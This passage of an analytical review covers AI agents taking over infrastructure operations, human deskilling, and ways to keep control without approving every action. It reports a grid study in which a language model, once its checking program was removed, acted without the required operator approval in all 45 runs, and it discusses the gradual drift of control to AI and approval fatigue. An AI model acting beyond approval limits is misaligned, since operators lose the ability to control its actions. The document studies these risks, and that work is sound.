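1. The intake agent classifies the fault, judges its urgency, and decides whether the system is able to handle it.
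2. The planning agent identifies the most likely cause and writes a plan, including how to recognise success and when to give up.
3. The execution agent obtains permission to work on the router, records its current state, and carries out the plan one step at a time.
4. The verification agent checks that the router is healthy, watches it for a set period, and reverses the change if the fix has failed.

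Before any action is taken on the router, the system estimates how many services and customers a mistake would affect. If the number is too high, it blocks the action and calls a person. It also calls a person if one of the agents stops responding.

The agents follow playbooks based on engineers' past work. Software records how engineers resolve incidents, looks for patterns, turns them into explicit procedures, and tests those procedures on past incidents. Malik presents this as a way to preserve knowledge that only senior engineers had. The playbooks do preserve that knowledge, but engineers who no longer handle those incidents may lose it.

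How much an agent may do depends on its level of autonomy:

| Level | Name | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggests an action | Carry it out |
| 1 | Supervised | Acts after approval | Approve each action first |
| 2 | Monitored | Acts without asking | Review the action afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Acts without asking, in approved categories | Take no part in individual incidents |
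| 4 | Self-improving | Also refines its own procedures | Not specified |

To move up a level, an agent must meet thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: how many incidents it resolves correctly, how quickly it resolves them, how often it acts wrongly or unnecessarily, how often the system has to reverse its changes, and how often people override it. If it fails too often in one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Frequent overrides also trigger a review.

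Malik describes both the promotion and demotion of agents as automatic. People set the thresholds, but an agent could then gain write authority over a new category because its results had stayed good, without a manager deciding at the time to grant it. This is a concrete example of control passing to AI through small, sensible steps.

The emergency return to advice is a safeguard that also depends on whether staff can handle every incident themselves. Suppose a network has 1,000 incidents a week and agents resolve 800 of them, so staff handle 200. If the system goes back to giving advice, staff have to resolve all 1,000, which is five times their usual work.

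The headline result, that agents resolve more than 90% of incidents without human help, applies only to well-understood faults. If such faults make up 30% of incidents, a 90% success rate means that agents resolve 27% of all incidents. If such faults make up 80%, agents resolve 72%. The system covers only some types of incident, and people still deal with unfamiliar failures. Incidents that involve both the network and other systems remain difficult.

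For the incidents that agents do resolve, repair time fell from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of fixes were unnecessary, and Malik reports that none of these affected customers. These results are impressive if they hold up, but Malik works for Azure Networking and gives no incident counts or override rates. People also probably fix easy faults fastest, so a comparison with the average human repair time would overstate the improvement.

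*From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) describes people in such a system as auditors and policy setters. They handled the exceptions at the earlier, rule-based stage of automation, and before that they investigated and fixed everything themselves.

Microsoft may have gone further with its AI supercomputers. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026) announces a mid-December talk by Diego Iruretagoyena, an engineer at Microsoft AI. According to the announcement, each new cluster required more people and more written procedures a year ago. Now AI agents handle routine failures, and the human effort needed to manage the machines across Microsoft's US data centres stays "near-constant" as the company adds clusters. The agents choose from a fixed set of actions and gain autonomy gradually.

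An announcement is weak evidence, and this one gives no numbers for staff, clusters or failures. But if it is accurate, each cluster gets less human attention as the number of clusters grows.

### What published research supports

All of these accounts come from the companies that built the systems or their employees. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an academic audit from November, gives a much more modest picture. It examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. The researchers classified each system by the most it did during evaluation without a new human decision, rather than by what its designers intended it to do eventually.

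Fourteen of the systems only gave advice. Six could also choose what data to investigate, but couldn't change anything. None was at the next level, where a system acts after a person approves. Two, Nissist and STRATUS, were allowed to make changes within fixed limits.

Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. The evidence for it comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, and its designers guarantee that it won't leave a service worse off, provided that nothing else is changing the system at the same time and every undo works faithfully. Researchers have tested STRATUS in simulated environments, but the first condition would be hard to meet in a busy cloud, where engineers and other programs constantly make changes.

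Neither system has a controlled result from production. Getting one would mean comparing recovery times and side effects on a live service with and without the system, which is difficult because mistakes would harm real customers. Zhao and colleagues found only one such result in the wider literature, for an earlier system called Narya, which predicts failures and acts in advance to protect virtual machines. Narya doesn't use a language model. Its developers could measure the outcome over 15 months because it had only a few possible actions and a clear definition of success.

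A separate review, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), also finds the evidence strongest for agents that read and diagnose and much weaker for those that make changes. It recommends that evaluators record whether another operator could safely take over an incident partway through. An agent might fix most faults quickly but still do badly on this measure if it leaves a confusing situation when it fails.

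### Learned schedulers and simple rules

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to replace hand-written scheduling rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) conclude in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that companies still don't use reinforcement learning for this in production at scale. Companies continue to use hand-written rules to spread requests across servers and place services on machines. Google adds machine learning to a conventional rule to decide how many copies of a service to run. The evidence for using reinforcement learning to divide up processors and memory comes only from simulations.

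An experiment by Khilji and colleagues suggests why published successes haven't led to adoption. They tested a learned controller that adjusts the number of copies of a service, using readings that were ten seconds old. It lowered cost by 965 units compared with the simple rule supplied with the simulator. But the simple rule was reacting to the old readings by swinging between too many copies and too few. The researchers then built a rule equivalent to the standard one in Kubernetes, which ignores small deviations and waits five minutes before removing copies. Against this rule, the learned controller's advantage shrank to 23 units. In the other three conditions they tested, including ordinary operation, the Kubernetes rule had the lower cost.

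The learned controller also made about 1,500 configuration changes in each test period under ordinary conditions, compared with 56 for the simulator's rule. Its scoring formula gave these changes a weight of only 1%, so they barely affected the score. An operator might care much more about a 27-fold increase in configuration changes.

Khilji and colleagues say only that current evidence can't settle whether learning is a good way to control services, and they blame a research culture that rewards beating convenient baselines. Another learned scheduler in the study did beat two conventional ones, although the released software can't reproduce the comparison behind its published 21% advantage.

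*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers scheduling more widely and identifies four cases in which companies routinely use systems with learned components. All four are industrial, in areas such as chip-making and processing naphtha, an oil product. None of the computing examples got beyond testbeds. Even when a system is in routine use, people may still make the final decision. Lenovo, for example, introduced its system across four plants and 43 production lines, but its planners still review and modify the schedules.

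Liu and colleagues warn that their numbers don't measure how common such systems are. Google's lifetime model, for example, has been running since early 2024 but isn't one of their four cases.

### How both pictures can be true

The company accounts and the academic reviews conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different periods. Thirteen of the 22 systems in the audit date from 2023 or 2024 and only one from 2026, while Malik's paper and the accounts from NVIDIA and QCon AI are all from this year. Zhao and colleagues also excluded claims that appeared only in marketing, and they graded systems on published evaluations. A company that gives an agent write authority without publishing anything about it would not appear in their count.

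The studies also measure different things. Khilji and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning has replaced the rules that control a service. Google's lifetime model doesn't count as such a replacement, because it learned from past examples and supplies one score among many. At Azure, agents could resolve nearly every familiar router fault while engineers still handle the incidents that take down a whole service. So "AI fixes 90% of faults" can be true of one category of fault even if no complete service runs without people.

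The narrow categories may matter more for the argument about drift. If a company keeps adding well-understood faults one at a time, the list could eventually cover most of its operations, and the incidents left off it would be the rare and difficult ones. Some companies have started such lists, but current evidence doesn't show how quickly the lists are growing or whether they will level off.

### Power-grid control rooms

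In electricity transmission, AI has moved much less far from advice to action. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) report in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* that certified operators still make the decisions that change the grid's state, such as switching equipment in or out. The researchers built an assistant that lets an operator ask questions in ordinary language and run simulations, but it did not control the grid. They tested it on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model that uses measurements from the real one.

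The language model in this system can only propose actions. A separate program checks every proposal and enforces four rules: the model may use only approved tools, it has a limited number of steps, it needs an operator's approval for anything with side effects, and every number shown to the operator must come from a calculation or database, not the model. On a benchmark of 118 tasks, the main model succeeded in 93.7% of runs. The rules held in all 1,416 runs of a separate test with four models, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% on tasks like these.

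When Mylonas and colleagues removed the checking program, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. Only 39.2% of its answers still had numbers that the data supported. In this design, the assistant stays advisory because other software blocks its actions, and the operator would lose that protection if somebody turned off the checks to save time.

Most earlier grid assistants are further from live operation. Among those Mylonas and colleagues compare, X-GridAgent ran on an artificial version of the Texas grid, and GridMind used standard test cases. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap between what benchmarks test and what real operation demands in power systems and three other fields.

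Grid operators need to find generator settings that meet demand cheaply without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also raised the share of these problems for which a neural network found a workable solution, from 14% to over 88%. This could make planning much faster, but up to 12% of problems would still need another method, and the research did not involve a control room.

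### What nobody counts

No public source gives the share of operating decisions that AI makes in cloud computing, communications or power, and a single percentage would be hard to interpret. A Borg cell that takes in 10,000 tasks a minute makes 14.4 million placements a day, while a network team might deal with a few hundred incidents. If each placement and each incident counted as one decision, who handled the incidents would barely affect the percentage. It is also unclear how to count AlphaEvolve's rule, which influences placements every minute although the AI finished its work long ago.

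There are also no public figures on more useful measures, including how many companies let AI agents change live systems, which kinds of change they allow, how often they have given an agent more authority and later taken it back, and how often people across the industry override agents. For services where agents now do most routine repairs, nobody publishes how many engineers could still do those repairs by hand, or how long it would take them.

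## Do people stay able to supervise systems that usually work?

Engineers who no longer make routine repairs still have to step in when the automation can't fix a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody knew how to automate. Many of these tasks are rare and difficult, and people get less practice for them because the machine does the easy work.

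An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over after something has gone wrong, so they may not know whether the fault or their own clumsy correction is making the output swing.

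Her argument raises three possibilities that researchers can test separately: people may stop paying attention to automation that usually works, lose skills they don't use, or accept the automation's mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. These problems need different remedies, since more training won't help an engineer who could diagnose a fault but isn't looking.

### Attention and effort

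Citing laboratory research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring requires an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

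On-call cloud engineers already rely on alarms, so the half-hour limit probably matters less to them than to someone who approves a long stream of actions that are almost always correct. Someone who follows Microsoft's advice to review an agent's actions for two to four weeks could do a lot of this approving.

Some newer evidence comes from medicine, where AI can mark suspicious spots on a video or an X-ray. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors looking for growths in the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. In another, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. The X-ray result is more worrying, because doctors who move their eyes less may still find every growth.

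People may also put in less effort after AI has helped them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 online participants a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the control group.

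However, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could give them the answers. When they repeated the experiment with 667 people and a test beforehand, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. So there is good evidence that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help can make people do slightly worse immediately afterwards, but weaker evidence that they give up more easily. The participants also had nothing to gain from a correct answer, whereas an engineer facing an outage has a strong reason to keep trying.

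### Skill among experienced doctors

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that AI had weakened doctors' unaided performance, and it treats this result as an early signal.

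The study compares results before and after AI was introduced, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these examinations. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before AI was introduced. That would be odd if the doctors had lost a little skill and the AI was making up for it. A change in patients or workload would explain the results at least as well as a loss of skill.

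Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
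| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. This study wasn't randomised either, and the inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during it, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a temporary habit but kept their skill. The October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one centre. However, the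 research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors might have improved in that time anyway.

These studies don't support a constant yearly rate of decay like the one in Sahoo's model. The Polish decline was about 21% in roughly three months. If it continued at that rate, the doctors' detection rate would fall to 39% of its original level after a year, and neither the Norwegian results nor the three-year study shows a decline close to that.

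The Polish doctors also kept examining patients without AI, which gave them regular practice. An engineer whose agents repair every familiar router fault may get no practice, so the colonoscopy studies test Bainbridge's argument under fairly mild conditions.

### Skill that never forms

Unlike experienced doctors, who can lose skills they already have, new engineers may never acquire the skills they need. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

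*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. After up to 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations. It was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. AI didn't save a significant amount of time.

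In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Like a human supervisor, these students could inspect every proposed edit, reject it, and read a summary of the agent's work, but many still didn't understand the code they had approved.

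When the students had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, because they started with better code. But among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

The effect looks smaller in Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Their 35 participants wrote one short program themselves and another with AI, then searched both for errors the researchers had inserted. On average, they found 11% more errors and worked 20% faster in their own code. Each program was only one method long, so the gap could be quite different for a system that takes an engineer months to learn.

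Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But the participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles difficult were presumably more likely to.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Humanwashing* cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse, but when it wasn't, the two together did better than either alone.

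*Humanwashing* is wrong to infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI system 95% and the two together 90%, the person makes the AI's decisions worse, but the outcome is still much better than without AI.

A reviewer can add errors without being careless. Let p be the share of a controller's decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate, and r the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses by mistake. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

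p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions:

| Per 10,000 decisions | Controller wrong 5% of the time | Controller wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 250 | 50 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 345 | 149 |

The reviewer reduces total errors only if the controller is wrong more than about 2% of the time, so review helps with the worse controller but adds errors with the better one. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in a data centre they usually aren't. Delaying a sensible restart may waste a few minutes, while approving a bad one could take down a service, so a reviewer who adds errors overall may still be worth keeping.

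Researchers have less direct evidence on how often people accept wrong advice. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that in field experiments, people using AI did better on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks beyond them. Automation bias would explain this.

But people don't always defer to the computer. Bainbridge described a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, people let the computer make most of the decisions when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. An engineer might therefore trust an agent too much on a quiet night and too little during a major outage.

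### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe.

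About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had taken actions that conflicted with their values. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

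The low rate for software gives little reassurance about people who run networks. Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because of GPS doesn't count, and an engineer who forgets how to repair a router probably wouldn't either. They also screened out purely technical conversations before rating the rest. The settings differ too, since someone who asks a chatbot about a relationship is usually alone, while a control room has trained staff, procedures and alarms.

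Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this finding may still carry over. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also preferred the agent, although they felt they understood their code less well. Supervisors' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that they are supervising well, which is a problem for any company that lets an agent act alone once reviewers have consistently approved its work.

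### When automation helps

Automation can prevent more errors than it causes. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. Suppose AI adds 12.5 percentage points when it is on, and doctors used to it do 6 points worse when it is off, as in Poland. Patients would still benefit overall unless the AI was off for more than two-thirds of examinations.

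The calculation is less reassuring for infrastructure, where average results could improve even as the worst days get worse. One patient's missed adenoma doesn't make the next patient's harder to find, but a controller may fail during a storm or a cyberattack, when every service needs help at once.

Automation can also give people time to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it by hand. In another study, people controlled a single simple control loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a realistic cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

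### Practice and displays

Whether AI help weakens people's skills seems to depend on how much of the thinking they still do. Fan describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In a smaller trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

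Liu and colleagues' second experiment had a similar result. People who had asked the assistant mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this is weaker evidence than the mathematics trial.

In a small medical study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better. A company could try the same approach with its engineers by having them diagnose a fault before they see the agent's answer.

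Bainbridge suggested that operators who already have the skills take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because their operators get so little practice at work, but this spending is hard to justify to managers who bought the system to save money.

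Bainbridge advised showing operators the target values next to the actual ones and making automatic systems fail obviously. A good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. For example, a scheduler might keep moving jobs away from failing machines, so that customers notice nothing until no healthy machines are left. But she also worried that people might learn little from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it.

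There is much less evidence for displays than for practice. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 16 people in which a diagram-based interface helped programmers see how the parts of an AI-built project fitted together. The accept and reject buttons in Balepur and colleagues' experiment were also a kind of supervisory display, but they clearly weren't enough.

### From one person to a team

Most of these studies tested people working alone, on one problem at a time. A cloud company has teams, which could make supervision easier because engineers can specialise and take turns, so that nobody watches for hours. But a team also has to share whatever practice is left. Suppose 20 engineers look after a network that has 1,000 routine faults a week. If they fix all of them by hand, each engineer gets 50 a week. If agents fix all but one, each engineer gets one about every 20 weeks. The team could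 keep some practice by having each engineer repair one extra fault by hand each week, which would take up only 2% of the faults.

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But if both rely on the same AI-written summary, and that summary leaves out important details, they may both miss the same half.

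Teams also need time to understand what is happening before they take over. Bainbridge wrote that operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer called in after an agent fails has had no such preparation. If the fault will spread within seconds, even a practised engineer won't have time to understand it. Bainbridge argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

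None of these experiments tested a team that supervised thousands of automated decisions a day, and most lasted less than a few months. Fan finds the same gap in research on AI and skills generally. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't measure what people can do unaided, and the trials that do measure it have at most about 1,000 participants. The gap is wider for network operators, because most of those participants were students, programmers or doctors who had used AI for anything from a few minutes to a few months, while an engineer might supervise the same agents for ten years.

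## Can people stay in control without approving each decision?

People control the temperature of a room without approving each decision the thermostat makes. Perhaps engineers can control a cloud platform or a power grid in much the same way, with limits on what an automated system may do, alarms that go off when it nears those limits, and a reliable way to stop it. This is the best reply to the argument for gradual loss of control. On this view, people will delegate nearly every decision but won't lose control by doing so.

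### The case against a signature on every action

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears. They say the person then either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. Approving every action is only one kind of oversight, and they consider it an extreme one.

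Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's alternatives to approving each decision come from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during use. A circuit breaker can halt operations when a reading crosses a set threshold, and a fail-safe can put a faulty system into a safe state. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a mistake does less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear reactors, where automated tools handle the parts that happen too fast for people, while people keep control of the whole.

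A similar idea appears in the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reviews that debate and concludes that people don't have to operate a system constantly to control it, but they do need to understand it, be able to intervene effectively, and remain responsible for what it does.

Some evidence suggests that approving each action works badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before it ran most commands, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless. But in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 (14%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *How we built Claude Code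 auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people use more judgement when deciding what an agent should try to do than when approving each step.

### How limits work on a power grid

Suppose two identical power lines supply a city, and each can carry 500 megawatts before it overheats. The lines run at 400 kilovolts, and the voltage has to stay between 380 and 420. Grid operators also follow a rule called N-1, which means that the network must keep working if any single component fails. An AI controller looks for the cheapest way to supply the city and may change the flow whenever it likes. Before each change, a separate program calculates what would happen if one line failed:

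| Proposed total flow | Flow on each line | Flow on one line if the other fails | City voltage after the failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 MW | 235 MW | 470 MW | 388 kV | Allowed |
| 490 MW | 245 MW | 490 MW | 378 kV | Blocked: voltage too low |
| 530 MW | 265 MW | 530 MW | 374 kV | Blocked: line too hot and voltage too low |

All three proposals look safe while both lines are working, and a tired operator might approve any of them. The program applies the same check to every proposal. If the controller acts every four seconds, the program makes 21,600 checks a day, far more than people could. Human reviewers could check only a small sample of the growing cloud company's decisions. A limit applies to every decision, but it can prevent only errors that would break it.

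People still choose the controller's goal and the limits. They might set an alarm for when the flow has stayed close to a limit for an hour, which could mean the controller isn't working well. They also choose what happens when somebody presses stop. The city needs power whether or not the controller is running, so a useful stop has to hand the lines over to something else, such as a simple fixed schedule or an operator who knows how to run them.

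Under Chin and colleagues' definition, these operators are in control as long as they can change the goal and reliably get the new result, whether or not they approve individual flows.

### Planning for the worst day

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach using operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions under constraints. Its main claim is that a system with more autonomy needs more structure around it. Mathematics can recommend a plan when people make the decisions, but when an AI system makes them, somebody has to write what amounts to a constitution, specifying what the system may do, which limits it can never break, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

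That constitution includes a ladder of responses. If a reading crosses a hard threshold, the system's choice of actions automatically narrows. If the problem persists, the system switches to a simpler, more cautious policy. If the risk stays high, it can't commit to anything until a person authorises it. Each step has an owner and leaves a record. More sensitive alarms catch more problems but also produce more false alarms for people to review, so setting the thresholds is a compromise.

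Dai and colleagues also want designers to judge a controller by how it does under bad conditions, because a good average can hide a disaster. In symbols, they choose the decision rule θ that solves

min over θ of [ max over P of E(cost of θ under P) ]

where P ranges over the plausible patterns of events and E is the average cost. For example, suppose rule A costs 100 on a normal day and 1,000 in a storm, while rule B costs 110 and 300. If storms come on 1% of days, A is cheaper on average, at 109 against about 112. But if storms could come on as many as 5% of days, A's average could reach 145 and B's only about 120. Rule B is the better choice if nobody knows how common storms will be.

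This protects people only against the conditions that designers consider plausible. The paper is a design proposal, so it gives no evidence that any company has run infrastructure this way with modern AI agents. But power grids are an encouraging precedent. Dai and colleagues note that grid operators already plan for failures under published standards, and some studies test what happens when a second component fails after operators have responded to the first failure.

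### Matching oversight to the job

A single kind of oversight is unlikely to suit a whole network. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes for critical infrastructure:

| Mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Set safety constraints in advance | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watch, and step in if needed | Steady operation and predicting maintenance |
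| In the loop | Approve each action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| In command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and large-scale failures |

They then match the modes to sectors. In energy, people would be on or in the loop, and in command during large outages. In hospitals, people would be in the loop by default. In space, where signals take a long time to arrive, routine work could be fully automated. Most of their examples are robots, such as drones that inspect power lines, so the four modes are more useful than the sector recommendations for a scheduler or a grid controller.

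A network might sensibly use several modes at once and switch between them, but people would then have to take command in an unexpected crisis after months of mostly watching. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information worsen people's judgement in a crisis, and recommend simulations and exercises. The evidence on skills suggests these would have to be frequent.

### Who changes the limits?

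People need to revise the limits they set on AI as networks grow and equipment changes. The danger is that they will relax those limits a little after each year without serious problems. Microsoft's Azure agents, for instance, can automatically gain autonomy when their results stay good.

New Claude Code users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. People who found the agent untrustworthy may have stopped using it, so this doesn't prove that individuals grew more willing to skip approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced approval with monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

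People may rely on a limit that someone else changes. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting on most of its subscriptions so that an AI checker, instead of the user, judges Claude Code's actions. Users can switch this back, but many people never change default settings.

Some limits are harder to relax than others. Physics determines how much heat a power line can bear, and a manager who ignored that limit would soon damage the line. But the number of customers an agent may affect without asking is a matter of judgement. If a company raised that number from 1,000 to 2,000 and nothing went wrong, it would be easy to argue for 4,000.

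A few years without a serious failure are poor evidence that raising a limit is safe. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 1% each year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If looser limits tripled the yearly risk to 3%, that chance would still be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so managers would probably see no failures in either case.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a good answer in *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems. They predict that agents will earn autonomy in normal conditions but need to justify it in rare ones. They would therefore give an agent more autonomy only on evidence from rare conditions, however many uneventful hours it had run. They would also test it again whenever its memory or tools changed, because it would no longer be the same system that had passed. This could work, but the testing would be expensive, and people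 would have to keep paying for it during the years when it seemed unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about incentives. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, mostly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. This is plausible for errors that customers notice but less reassuring about drift, because the service keeps working well and customers have no reason to leave. The essay also discusses exceptions, including competitive races and companies so large that their failure would bring down many others.

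In more recent work, Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors recommend measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The distinction matters for setting limits because engineers can forbid the one task in twenty that an agent always fails, but they have no obvious task to forbid if it fails at any task one time in twenty.

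### Permitted steps, unwanted results

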